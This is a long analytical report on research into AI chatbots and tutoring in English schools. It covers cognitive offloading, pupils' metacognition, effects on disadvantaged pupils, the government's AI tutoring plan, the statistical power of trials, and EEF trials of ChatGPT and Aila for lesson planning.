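The results are mixed, and several of the samples are tiny. The largest relevant trial isn't in the table. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues added an AI tutor to a maths practice platform used by almost 7,000 American pupils aged roughly 11 to 14. The tutor helped pupils correct their mistakes, but they worked more slowly, attempted fewer questions and did no better overall on a later test. There was weak evidence of a benefit when pupils had to get three answers right in a row before moving on, but only on one of the exercises they had practised.

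Walker and colleagues conclude that some gains last up to a week, and that nobody has shown whether they last longer. A test after one to two weeks, in up to 63 schools, would therefore add to the evidence.

The trial could miss an effect like the one found in Brazil, where students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing a presentation and the others spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT users may have remembered less simply because they studied less. The same thing seems to happen outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper that FutureEd discusses, covers 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program. On later supervised questions, students' odds of solving problems that were easy to type into a chatbot fell by about 25% relative to graph problems that were harder to type in.

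In a revision session of fixed length, pupils can't use the chatbot to finish early. Contractor and Reyes' students also had a time limit, and those with AI spent as long learning as the others, but they spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. The Behavioural Insights Team may therefore find that standard mode does little harm in a supervised session, even if the same pupils would use it at home to halve their revision time.

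## Can pupils judge when to rely on AI?

How much a chatbot helps or harms pupils at home depends largely on what they choose to ask it. In the biology trial, the University of Leeds, University College London (UCL) and the National Centre for Social Research will explore how well Year 9 pupils judge when to hand a task to AI. The team will also test what pupils learn with and without AI, and what they still know around three weeks later.

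The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF) hasn't named the investigators, the biology topics or the measure of judgement. Sam Gilbert, whose group has studied this kind of decision for about a decade, works at UCL, but the EEF hasn't said whether Gilbert is involved.

The comparison of learning with and without AI will help show how much pupils' judgement matters. If AI harmed nearly every pupil's learning on nearly every topic, good judgement would just mean not using it. Judgement matters most if AI helps with some tasks and harms learning on others, which is roughly what the newer experiments suggest.

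### How people decide what to hand over

Much of the research on these decisions builds on *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), a review by the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert. They define offloading more broadly than the EEF does, as any physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding, such as tilting your head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on your phone.

Risko and Gilbert say in their review that people decide whether to use a tool by comparing how likely they are to succeed, and how much effort they would need, with and without it. But they can only go by their beliefs about their own abilities, which may be wrong. According to a summary of the review in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, such errors can lead people to make poor choices about when to use a tool. A pupil who thinks she is hopeless at biology may ask Gemini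 a question she would have got right.

Later experiments showed that confidence matters separately from ability. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which people set more reminders if they expected to forget more, even though their expectations were unrelated to how much they forgot.

### How researchers measure a good decision

To tell whether someone relies on a tool too much, researchers need to know what the best choice would have been. In *Optimal Use of Reminders*, Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) used a computer task that let them calculate the best choice for each person.

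Participants drag numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. Some circles briefly appear in a colour that matches one of the other sides, and participants must drag these to the matching side when they reach them in the sequence. They can try to remember the side, or they can set a reminder by moving the circle next to it straight away.

In some rounds the researchers make her use her memory, and in others they make her use reminders, so they learn how accurate she is each way. In the remaining rounds she chooses. A correct answer from memory earns 10 points, while one with a reminder earns between 1 and 9, depending on the round. She should switch to reminders once they are worth more than her break-even value:

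break-even value = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

Suppose she remembers 55% of the coloured circles unaided and gets all of them right with reminders. Without reminders she averages 5.5 points per circle, so she should accept them at 6 points per circle and refuse them at 5. If she got only 95% right with reminders, her break-even value would rise to about 5.8 points.

Someone who remembers 80% should refuse anything below 8 points. Counting reminders would therefore be misleading, because frequent use makes sense for people with poor memories but loses points for those who remember well. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* describes the ideal as using such tools "as often as necessary but as seldom as possible".

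Studies with this task have consistently found that people use reminders too much. In the first experiment of Ngai and Gilbert's *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), adults without special training remembered 65% of the circles. On average, they should have switched to reminders at about 6.7 points, but they switched at about 5.1. This mistake didn't lose them many points. At 6 points, a typical member of the group would have earned about 5.8 points per circle with reminders and 6.5 from memory.

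This is partly because people underrate themselves. The same adults had expected to remember only 47% of the circles. But in *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, a brain-imaging study that used a similar task, people's predictions matched their accuracy.

People also dislike mental effort. According to Gilbert and colleagues' review, even when easy practice and praise had made participants overconfident, they still used too many reminders. Paying people for their scores reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Habit plays a part too. People who had been forced to use reminders in one phase of an experiment tended to keep using them when they had a free choice. Pupils may likewise use a chatbot mainly out of habit.

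The review also covers a study by Redshaw and colleagues of children aged about 7 to 13. Those aged 11 and over set more reminders when they had more to remember, as adults do. Children under nine set as many reminders for one item as for three, even though they knew they were more likely to forget three. Year 9 pupils are 13 or 14, so they are probably old enough to make this kind of decision sensibly when the task is simple.

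### Why schoolwork is harder to judge

If a reminder gets someone to the dentist on time, it doesn't matter that she never memorised the appointment. But a biology teacher usually has no use for pupils' homework answers. She sets the questions so that pupils learn from working them out.

The best choice for finishing the homework can therefore be the worst one for learning. Suppose a pupil has ten questions on photosynthesis, which she half understands, and ten on inheritance, which she has never been able to follow. These figures are invented:

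| Topic and method | Correct in homework | Correct in a test three weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photosynthesis, on her own | 6 | 5 |
| Photosynthesis, with a chatbot | 10 | 3 |
| Inheritance, on her own | 1 | 1 |
| Inheritance, with a chatbot | 10 | 4 |

She gets the best homework marks by using the chatbot for everything. To do best on the test, she should use it for inheritance and do photosynthesis herself. That would give her 9 marks out of 20, compared with 7 if she always used the chatbot and 6 if she never did. She can't tell this from her homework marks, because she gets full marks with the chatbot on both topics.

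She also gets very little feedback on her decision. In the circle task, participants try both methods many times in a short session. The pupil waits three weeks for her test, and even then she finds out only how well her chosen method worked. If she gets three photosynthesis questions right, she can't know that she would have got five with the other method.

Using AI might make pupils worse at judging when to rely on it. Liu and colleagues found that participants solved fewer problems after losing access to GPT-5. They think people who use AI come to expect immediate answers and miss the experience of working through difficulties. If so, a pupil who regularly uses a chatbot may have little idea of what she could do with ten more minutes of effort. The experiments didn't test this explanation over months of use.

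In a review published a few months before ChatGPT came out, Gilbert and colleagues thought fears about such tools were overstated. They objected that critics were predicting long-term harm from short-term evidence, and that refusing a useful tool has drawbacks too. In the 2020 reminder experiments, people forgot roughly 45% of items when they relied on memory and only about 5% with reminders. In another experiment, using reminders didn't weaken people's unaided memory afterwards, at least in the short term. This is reassuring about reminders but less so about homework, because the participants weren't trying to learn anything they would need later.

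### What the Leeds team could measure

The Leeds team must decide what counts as a good choice. If it judges pupils by how well they complete the immediate task, it will often reward copying. The test three weeks later is a much better standard, but using it makes measurement harder.

The team could adapt the circle task by having each pupil study some topics with AI and others without it, and letting them choose for the rest. It could then check whether pupils chose AI for the topics on which it helped them most. But the original task uses 80 coloured circles to measure one person's accuracy with and without reminders, and a biology test with 20 or 30 questions couldn't measure an individual pupil's benefit from AI nearly as precisely. Averaging across pupils would help, but the team would then learn more about whether pupils in general choose well than about which pupils do.

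It would be easier to ask pupils to predict their test scores and compare the predictions with the results. Psychologists call the match between the two "calibration". Measuring it would show whether pupils know how much they have learned, but not whether they use that knowledge when deciding whether to open a chatbot. The youngest children in Redshaw and colleagues' study had the knowledge but didn't use it.

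A Danish project may eventually provide longer-term evidence. According to the Carlsberg Foundation's *Generative AI in Education* (2025), Guido Makransky of the University of Copenhagen received 13 million Danish kroner (roughly £1.5m) to study how generative AI affects learning and self-regulation. The project combines laboratory experiments with classroom studies that follow pupils over time.

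### Do learners overrate what AI has taught them?

In *Beware of metacognitive laziness* (2024), which the Education Endowment Foundation cites in its call for research, Fan and colleagues compared university students who used ChatGPT for essay writing with students who had human teachers. They saw a risk of "metacognitive laziness" among the ChatGPT users, meaning that students would rely on the tool to plan and check their work as well as to do it.

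That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and "laziness" is a loaded word. A student who only wants a good essay may be sensible to let ChatGPT plan it. She has made a mistake only if she wanted to learn from the essay or believes she learned from it.

Newer research suggests that AI can make people more confident than they should be. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who could use ChatGPT freely became more confident, even though they accepted a substantial amount of wrong advice from it. They also showed more self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame something else for failure. The researchers suspect that fluent, complete-looking answers boost confidence, but they couldn't confirm this because they didn't vary how fluent the answers were. They also measured students' confidence in their decisions, not their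 confidence that they had learned something.

The most relevant evidence from English schools is Kreijkes and colleagues' experiment, in which Year 10 pupils rated the chatbot as more helpful than note-taking but learned less from it. Had they planned their revision on that basis, they would have chosen the worse method. But the pupils weren't expecting a test and may have been judging how easily they got through the passage.

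*Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* suggests that learners may overrate themselves because they judge by finished work that AI has improved. This is plausible, but researchers have rarely measured it. *Metacognition in AI-Supported Second Language Learning*, a review of 60 studies, found only one that checked how accurately learners judged themselves, and that study used a diagnostic feedback system instead of generative AI. The review covers only language learning. Researchers can check learners' accuracy by asking them how well they know each item and then testing them on it, a method the review describes as neither new nor expensive.

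A pupil could easily underrate herself, as people tended to do in the circle task, and still become overconfident after using AI. She might ask the chatbot for help because she underestimates what she can do alone, then mistake its clear explanation for her own knowledge and stop studying too soon.

The effect of overconfidence on her next decision is less obvious. Lodge and Loble, who set out the main argument that AI weakens learning, expect pupils who overrate their learning to rely on AI more. In the reminder experiments, more confident people relied on the tool less. Both could be true, because a pupil who thinks the chatbot taught her well will probably use it again, while one who thinks she is now good at biology may try the next task alone. The Leeds team could investigate this by asking pupils how confident they are before and after they use AI.

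### Can pupils learn to judge better?

There is some encouraging experimental evidence for teaching pupils to use AI well instead of keeping it away from them. Ngai and Gilbert gave adults five practice rounds of the circle task. Participants predicted before each round how many circles they would remember, and afterwards saw how many they had. In the first experiment, with 164 people, this training halved their average bias towards reminders, from 1.6 points to 0.8.

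A second experiment, with 416 people, tested which part of the training mattered:

| Training | Average gap between predicted and actual accuracy | Average distance from the best switching point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practice only | 25 percentage points | 2.4 points |
| Practice and predictions | 28 percentage points | 2.3 points |
| Practice, predictions and actual results | 18 percentage points | 1.9 points |
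| All of these, plus a statement that they had over- or underestimated themselves | 19 percentage points | 2.0 points |

People improved when they could compare their predictions with their results. Making predictions alone didn't help, and telling people whether their predictions were too high or too low added no further improvement.

The full training improved people's choices by a small amount, about 0.26 SD, compared with practice only. Ngai and Gilbert had expected it to reduce the average bias towards reminders, as it had in the first experiment, but it didn't. Instead, it moved individuals closer to their own best choice, which meant more reminders for some people and fewer for others. That is arguably a better outcome, but the evidence for it is weaker because the researchers hadn't registered that analysis in advance.

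Participants also had a financial reason to choose well, since the top half earned an extra £1. An earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, offered no bonus. Nine rounds of similar training made people's predictions more accurate but didn't change how they used reminders. The later study also used a more sensitive version of the task, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference. Still, knowing your own abilities probably changes your behaviour more when you have a reason to care about the result.

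A biology teacher could try something similar at almost no cost by having pupils study one topic with a chatbot and another without it, predict their scores in a quiz the following week, and then compare the results with their predictions. A pupil who expected 8 out of 10 on the chatbot topic and got 4 would learn that she had overestimated how well she knew it, which perfect homework would not have shown her. The teacher might need to repeat the exercise with other topics, because one topic may have been harder than the other. It is uncertain whether feedback after a week would work as well as the feedback Ngai and Gilbert gave after every round.

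The evidence from training with chatbots is thinner. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, researchers randomly assigned some students to a version that encouraged reflection. Those students accepted wrong advice less often and judged more accurately how much they relied on ChatGPT. But better reflection may not lead to more learning. *Artificial intelligence in higher education and graduate employability* describes a study of 68 Chinese university students who learned with generative AI, either with or without metacognitive prompts. The prompts improved some measures of how students managed their learning but made no significant difference to academic performance. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

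Some critics think temptation is a bigger problem for pupils than poor judgement. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, argues that teenagers are willingly automating their thinking and learning less, while adults seem unwilling to stop them. The economist David Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more hopeful after reading more than 75 studies, but also stresses temptation. He compares students to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He thinks students can benefit from AI if they restrain themselves in advance.

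The reminder research gives these critics some support, because people used too many reminders even when they were overconfident. A pupil who knows that copying won't help her in a test may still copy late at night. Training her to predict her scores would not help much, but a chatbot locked in guided mode or more work in class might.

The Leeds trial could help schools distinguish pupils who wrongly expect to remember what they copy from those who correctly expect to forget it and copy anyway, if the team measures pupils' predictions as well as their choices. The first group needs better feedback, while the second needs fewer temptations or a stronger reason to learn. The EEF's description doesn't mention any training for pupils, so teachers would probably have to wait for another trial to find out whether either problem can be fixed.

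## Will disadvantaged pupils gain or lose?

A chatbot can raise a school's average score and still leave its poorest pupils further behind. Suppose it adds 0.05 SD to the scores of pupils on free school meals and 0.20 SD to everyone else's. Both groups gain, but the gap between them grows by 0.15 SD, or about two months' progress on the Education Endowment Foundation's (EEF's) scale.

In 2024–25, 25.6% of disadvantaged pupils got at least a grade 5 in both English and maths GCSE, compared with 52.8% of other pupils (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). The Education Endowment Foundation is a charity whose purpose is to narrow this gap, so it asked in its call for the AI research whether disadvantaged pupils might get different results because of how they use AI, how much access they have and how much support they get.

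### Reasons to expect a gain or a loss

Optimists hope AI will give poorer pupils the tutoring that richer families buy. The Sutton Trust's *Private Tutoring 2026* reports that the share of 11- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales who have ever had a private tutor rose from 18% in 2005 to 29% in 2025. According to the Morning Star newspaper, the share was 23% among the less affluent and 30% among the most affluent. This gap is smaller than talk of a "privileged few" suggests, but the figures don't cover how many hours of tutoring each group had or how good the tutors were.

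Schools have also cut back on the tutoring they provide themselves. In a Sutton Trust poll, 37% of senior leaders said their schools had stopped offering it because the government ended the National Tutoring Programme, which subsidised tutoring mainly for lower-income pupils. Many of these pupils would now have no tutor if they didn't have an AI one.

Pessimists expect AI to help most where pupils already have knowledge, devices and support. A pupil who partly understands a topic can ask a precise question and spot a strange answer, while one who is lost may not know what to ask. In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already stronger in maths gained much more from Gemini. Unequal use could widen the attainment gap even if AI worked equally well for everyone. If AI added 0.2 SD for each pupil who used it, and 60% of better-off pupils used it but only 30% of disadvantaged pupils did, the gap would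 grow by 0.06 SD.

There are signs of unequal support. Latham and Montacute (2025), in *Artificial advantage?*, a report for the Sutton Trust, surveyed teachers in private and state schools:

| What teachers reported | Private schools | State schools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They had formal training in AI | 45% | 21% |
| They had informal training in AI | 77% | 45% |
| Their school had a clear staff strategy for using AI | 27% | 9% |
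| Nobody had clear responsibility for monitoring AI use | 42% | 57% |

The EEF works with state schools, so the smaller differences among state schools matter more for its question. In those with the most affluent intakes, 26% of teachers had formal training, compared with 18% in the least affluent. The 2025 survey covers teachers, so it can't show whether pupils learn more with AI when their teachers are trained.

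Latham and Montacute also say many poorer pupils still lack a laptop for homework. They want the government to guarantee a device to every pupil who qualifies for the Pupil Premium, the extra funding schools get for disadvantaged pupils. Some schools already provide devices themselves. Thistle Hill Academy, a primary school in Kent where 54% of pupils qualify, gives one to every child from Year 3 up.

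Their other worry is a two-tier system, in which richer children have human tutors and poorer children have software of unknown quality. Researchers have little direct evidence on any of this. In March 2026 Fesler and colleagues found that AI's effect on educational equity was "largely unexamined" in studies that can show cause and effect.

### The government's AI tutoring plan

The UK government is acting on the optimistic view. On 26 January 2026 it announced it would develop AI tutoring tools with teachers and technology companies, begin trialling them in secondary schools later that year, and make them available by the end of 2027. The government's *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools* describes the plan as "levelling the playing field".

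The figure of 450,000 seems to be roughly the number of pupils on free school meals in Years 9 to 11, rather than an estimate of how many would learn more. The government later gave the same figure for Years 9 and 10 alone on its web page *AI Classroom Tutors*. In its January announcement, it also promised that the tools would push the most able pupils further, which may be a good aim but could widen the gap between disadvantaged pupils and others.

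The announcement says that one-to-one tutoring can speed up learning by around five months. As Chantler-Hicks points out, this figure comes from EEF research on tutoring by teachers, teaching assistants and other adults. This tutoring worked best in sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. EEF chief executive Becky Francis said the evidence on AI tutoring was "in its infancy" and called for careful monitoring. Susannah Hardyman, who runs the charity Impetus, thought AI could extend some parts of tutoring if human tutors and teachers kept pupils engaged.

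In April the UK government invited companies to bid to build AI tutoring tools, offering up to eight of them £300,000 each. The government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* says the tools will cover English, maths, science and modern languages for Years 9 and 10, and that every bidder must show how its product would benefit disadvantaged pupils.

Eight companies won contracts under the programme in mid-June, but Google dropped out within weeks and PA Consulting replaced it, according to *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools* (Kenney, 2026). The government wouldn't discuss the negotiations, but said it moves to the next supplier when it can't agree terms. The other seven companies, including Pearson and Eedi, remained. In September the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation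 and Technology (DSIT), which was managing the programme jointly with the Department for Education. At that point it was unclear who would take over DSIT's share of the work, or whether the tools would be chatbots.

The contracts also cover only research and development. According to DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, the government would procure the tools separately. That leaves a lot to do by the end of 2027.

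Human tutors are worried too. In June their professional body asked ministers to consult tutors before introducing the tools, citing a lack of human oversight and risks to pupils' safety (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). Tutors have an interest in the outcome, but some evidence supports them. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) covers a study in which an AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback. The comparison with humans matters most if schools use the software to justify cutting their remaining human tutoring.

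Downes (2026), in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, summarises the education researcher Ben Williamson's objection to the whole approach, which is that England is moving from prototypes to pilots to a national standard without enough public debate about whether it wants AI tutoring. Trials can't settle whether England wants AI tutoring, but they could show that the tools don't work. Yet the government set its delivery date before it had any results.

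It also can't rely on what companies say about their products. A pilot backed by the Department for Education found that many firms made claims about their products' impact, most of which were "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas, 2026, *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*).

### What older technology did for disadvantaged pupils

Research on educational technology in general gives the pessimists some support. The EEF's *EdTech interventions for disadvantaged pupils* presents a July 2025 review that found technology improved learning on average but helped disadvantaged pupils less. The EEF concluded that technology could widen the gap between disadvantaged pupils and their peers, and in an October 2026 guide it told developers to make preventing this a priority. However, the averages for all pupils and for disadvantaged pupils may come from partly different sets of studies, since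 researchers often don't report results for disadvantaged pupils separately. The review also covers far more than chatbots.

The EEF's recent trial of Maths-Whizz suggests the opposite. Maths-Whizz is an adaptive tutoring system, which works differently from a chatbot. It first estimates a child's "maths age" from her answers, then keeps adjusting the level, pace and order of her activities. If a child keeps getting 1/2 + 1/4 wrong, such a system might take her back to equivalent fractions and return to addition once she has mastered them.

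A general-purpose chatbot mostly responds to what a pupil types. It can explain 1/2 + 1/4 in many ways if she asks, but she may not realise that her real problem is equivalent fractions. An adaptive system gives her less freedom, which may suit pupils who have large gaps in their knowledge and nobody at home to point them out.

Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Whizz Education*, tested Maths-Whizz with 10,369 pupils in Years 2 to 5 at 63 schools. Each arm used the software in some year groups but not others, so one set of schools might use it in Years 2 and 4, for instance, and another in Years 3 and 5. This gives every year group that uses the software a counterpart that doesn't, and every school can use it with some pupils.

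Pupils offered Maths-Whizz made one extra month's progress in maths, and those on free school meals made two. The EEF's *Maths-Whizz Intelligent Tutoring Programme* gives the effect sizes as 0.08 SD for all pupils and 0.14 SD for those on free school meals. If a quarter of the pupils were on free school meals, the rest gained about 0.06 SD, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by about 0.08 SD.

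The Maths-Whizz result is encouraging, and the EEF now recommends the programme to schools, as it does with only about 10% of those it evaluates. But pupils used Maths-Whizz on top of their normal maths lessons, for an average of 32 minutes a week, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. They were also aged six to ten, and the software chose their work for them. The result supports the idea that technology can narrow the gap, but it is weak evidence that Gemini or Copilot would do so for teenagers.

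### Why a gap is harder to detect than an average

A trial can be large enough to show that AI works on average but too small to show whether it works better for disadvantaged pupils than for others. Researchers estimate the average effect from every pupil in the trial. To compare the two groups, they have to estimate the effect on each separately, from fewer pupils, and then subtract one uncertain figure from the other.

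If researchers randomise individual pupils, and a share *p* of them are disadvantaged, then:

uncertainty about the gap ÷ uncertainty about the average = 1 ÷ √(p × (1 − p))

When a quarter of pupils are disadvantaged, the standard error of the difference in effect between them and other pupils is 2.3 times that of the average effect. The trial would need more than five times as many pupils to measure that difference as precisely as the average effect.

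The table below applies this to a trial with 1,600 pupils, half of whom get AI. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The last column shows the smallest effect the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting if the analysis doesn't adjust for earlier scores.

| What researchers estimate | Pupils | Standard error | Smallest effect they could reliably detect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
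| Average effect | 1,600 | 0.05 SD | 0.14 SD |
| Effect on disadvantaged pupils | 400 | 0.10 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Effect on other pupils | 1,200 | 0.06 SD | 0.16 SD |
| Difference between the two effects | 1,600 | 0.12 SD | 0.32 SD |

Suppose the true effects are 0.05 SD for disadvantaged pupils and 0.20 SD for the others. This trial would detect the average benefit about nine times in ten, but the widening gap only about one time in four. Most of the time, schools would learn that AI works on average but would get no reliable evidence about which pupils it works for.

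Small groups can also produce an apparent gap where none exists. If AI helped both groups equally, by 0.16 SD, then about half the time this trial would find a statistically significant benefit for the larger group but not for disadvantaged pupils. A newspaper might then report that AI helps only better-off pupils. To avoid this mistake, researchers have to test whether the effect differs between the two groups.

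They should also choose the groups in advance, because a team that checks ten unrelated groups has a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference even if none exists.

Trials that randomise whole classes or year groups partly avoid the problem. Variation between classes makes the average effect imprecise, but much of it cancels out when researchers compare disadvantaged pupils with the rest, because both groups are in the same classes. For Maths-Whizz, by a rough calculation, the standard error of the gap is 0.03 SD or a little more. The 0.08 SD advantage for pupils on free school meals is therefore probably real, though it would be less certain if it varied a lot between schools.

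### The Eedi trial and the three EEF trials

Eedi's trial, registered as *Bridging the Gap*, may provide the best test of how AI affects disadvantaged pupils in English-style secondary maths. It runs throughout the 2026–27 school year, and one of its two main outcomes is the effect on low-income pupils. The researchers first planned for about 5,900 pupils, but by July 2026 they expected about 15,000, in Years 7 to 9 at 28 UK schools.

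The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups in each school to use Eedi, so 42 year groups used it and 42 didn't. As in Eedi's earlier AI trials, a pupil who gives a wrong answer can be taken into a conversation with a tutor about what they have misunderstood. In this trial the AI starts the conversation, and the pupil can also ask for a live human tutor. This combines the diagnosis of an adaptive system with the conversation of a chatbot, so a good result wouldn't show that either would be enough alone, or that the AI would work without human tutors.

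The researchers expect to be able to detect an average effect of about 0.17 to 0.24 SD, but they give no equivalent figure for a change in the gap between low-income pupils and others. If a quarter of the pupils are low-income and the gap varies little between year groups, their assumptions imply that they could detect a change in the gap of less than 0.1 SD. The trial could therefore measure Eedi's effect on the gap more precisely than its average effect.

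How much disadvantaged pupils gain may depend largely on how their teachers use the software. Eedi says that one of its earlier trials worked and another didn't, and that in the unsuccessful one only 33% of teachers used the platform in class, while most just set homework on it. If schools with poorer intakes have less time and training to build the software into lessons, their pupils could gain less from the same product.

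We will probably learn less from the EEF's three trials about disadvantaged pupils than about pupils overall, because there will be fewer of them to compare. If the Leeds team recruits 1,000 pupils for its biology trial and a quarter are disadvantaged, each of two equal arms would have only about 125 disadvantaged pupils. In the science revision trial, each comparison between two arms uses only about two-thirds of the pupils.

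The trials also leave out pupils whose schools lack suitable computers or reliable internet, because those schools can't join. The science trial will test whether disadvantaged pupils learn as much from AI as other pupils when they can use it, but it won't measure how many would have it at home.

Researchers can get more precise answers by pooling trials. *Impact of EEF-funded trials on the educational attainment of pupils* (Uwimpuhwe, Kang and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 EEF trials to study 95,563 pupils who speak English as an additional language. The EEF could eventually do the same for disadvantaged pupils and AI, but it would need many more than three trials, and they would have to test similar enough uses of AI for the combined result to be meaningful.

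## Can randomised trials answer the question in time?

A single trial takes months to set up, run and write up, and the EEF would need many trials before it could pool their results. Some critics doubt that more trials would help much, because they think trials miss what matters most about children and AI.

### The case against relying on trials

A month before the EEF launched its three trials, the education academic Sandra Leaton Gray warned in *AI is exposing the limits of education's 'what works' obsession* (2026) that England may have become "very good at answering the wrong questions". She had just raised the same concern with MPs on the Education Select Committee.

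She accepts that trials can show rigorously whether a product works. But she thinks AI is becoming "part of the infrastructure of childhood", and she wants to know how children develop when they no longer need to do things for themselves, a question that testing products one at a time won't answer. A trial might find that a chatbot adds two months' progress in maths without measuring whether pupils also gave up sooner on hard problems or became less likely to ask a friend for help.

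She also objects to the EEF's influence. It is England's biggest funder of educational research, and the government has committed £302m to it. In her view, its success has narrowed what researchers study, pushing aside questions about childhood, relationships and inequality. She argues that whoever picks the outcome decides what counts as an improvement. She adds that 15 years of this evidence haven't solved the problem it was meant to address, citing a 2024 National Audit Office report on the attainment gap.

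The last point is the weakest. Head teachers can use trials to decide which programme to buy, but trials can't pay for it or make families less poor, and nobody knows how wide the gap would be without the trials.

Her point about childhood is much harder to answer, because no researcher can randomly assign children to grow up without AI. Researchers could instead follow heavy and light users for ten years, but the two groups would differ in many ways besides their use of AI. Such studies would still be worth doing alongside trials.

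Her main target is the £24m EdTech Testbed, which evaluates products. The three new trials come closer to her question because they examine what pupils learn when software does some of their thinking. But in its call for research, the Education Endowment Foundation said it expected each team's main outcome to be cognitive, such as knowledge or problem solving, and measured soon after pupils use AI. Motivation and resilience could be secondary outcomes. The main result would therefore not show any harm to a pupil who learned just as much biology with Gemini but became less willing to attempt a difficult question.

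### The EEF's case for trials

Schools have to decide now what to do about AI, whatever researchers can study. At the launch of the trials, EEF chief executive Becky Francis said that trustworthy evidence is essential for decisions about "when, where, and how AI should be used".

The evidence that schools could get sooner is often poor. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports on a new review that found serious flaws in the published meta-analyses of AI in education, which had mostly been favourable. Companies offer even less evidence. *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works* (Apfel) reports that an American non-profit looked at ten suppliers that had added AI to their teaching materials, and only one had outside evidence that the AI improved learning.

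The EEF also has a partial answer to the complaint that it tests one product after another. Its *Introducing our Core Components Project*, published three weeks before Leaton Gray's article, starts from a weakness in the EEF's own trials, which test whole programmes. A typical programme combines teaching strategies, materials, training and support, so it is hard to tell which parts mattered.

The EEF's researchers have therefore listed 78 components that programmes can contain, and have labelled more than 180 programmes the EEF has evaluated. One component is telling pupils how they are doing while they work. A teacher does this when she walks round the room commenting on pupils' writing, as does a teaching assistant who corrects a child reading aloud, or adaptive maths software that marks each answer immediately. If programmes with this component tend to do better, that finding could still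 be useful after any particular product has disappeared.

The EEF acknowledges that the list can't show which components work. Comparing programmes that have a component with programmes that lack it isn't a randomised comparison, so the two sets will differ in other ways. With 78 components and about 180 programmes, some combinations will also be too rare to say much about. A trial that varies one component, as the science revision trial does with guidance, gives stronger evidence.

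In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb reach a similar conclusion from the American research. Because a tool may change before anyone publishes a study of it, they suggest asking whether AI gives pupils more of the experiences already known to help them, such as solving complex problems, discussing ideas and having lasting relationships with teachers. This addresses Leaton Gray's concerns more directly than a list of teaching techniques does, but researchers still have to find out whether a chatbot provides those experiences or replaces them.

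### What happened when the EEF tested AI with teachers

The EEF has already completed two trials of generative AI, both on lesson planning. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), a research charity, evaluated them. The first trial used ChatGPT, and the second used Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lesson materials.

| | ChatGPT | Aila |
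| --- | --- | --- |
| Teachers | 259 in 68 secondary schools | 464 in 108 primary schools |
| Ten-week trial | Summer 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
| Comparison group | No generative AI | No Aila, but other AI allowed |
| Weekly planning time with the tool | 56 minutes (Year 7 and 8 science only) | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Time saved | 25 minutes, or 31% | 49 minutes, or 24% |
| Lessons planned with the tool | About a third | About 7% |
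| Results published | December 2024 | Autumn 2026 |

The details of the first trial come from TeachingTimes' *EEF report shows teachers using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning time* and Tes. The details of the second come from the EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* and the trial's project page, *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*.

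Both trials found a clear benefit, and teachers in the Aila group produced materials of no worse quality. But use of both tools fell over the ten weeks. A fifth of the teachers in the Aila group never used it, and fewer than one in five felt it had meaningfully changed their planning or teaching. Many didn't need to plan lessons from scratch, which is what Aila mainly does. Francis concluded that providing a tool isn't enough to get people to keep using it.

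The savings are surprisingly large for so little use. Aila teachers used the tool for 7% of lessons but saved 24% of their planning time. If every lesson took equally long to plan, they could have saved at most 7%, even if the tool worked instantly. The ChatGPT result has the same problem, because teachers mostly used it to plan just one activity in a lesson. Perhaps teachers used the tools for the lessons that would have taken longest to plan. But the Aila teachers recorded their own hours in weekly diaries and knew which group they were in, so some of the saving may come from inaccurate reporting. The EEF gave both results a "high" security rating. The pupil trials should be less exposed to reporting errors, since pupils will take tests instead of reporting how much they learned.

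The two trials also made different comparisons. In 2024, the comparison teachers were supposed to avoid generative AI, so the trial compared planning with ChatGPT to planning without any generative AI. A year later, the comparison teachers could use ChatGPT or anything else except Aila. The 49 minutes therefore measure what Aila added to whatever teachers already used, which could be much less than the benefit of AI as a whole. Once a technology is common, this may be the only comparison researchers can make. The Education Endowment Foundation says about half of teachers now use AI at least monthly.

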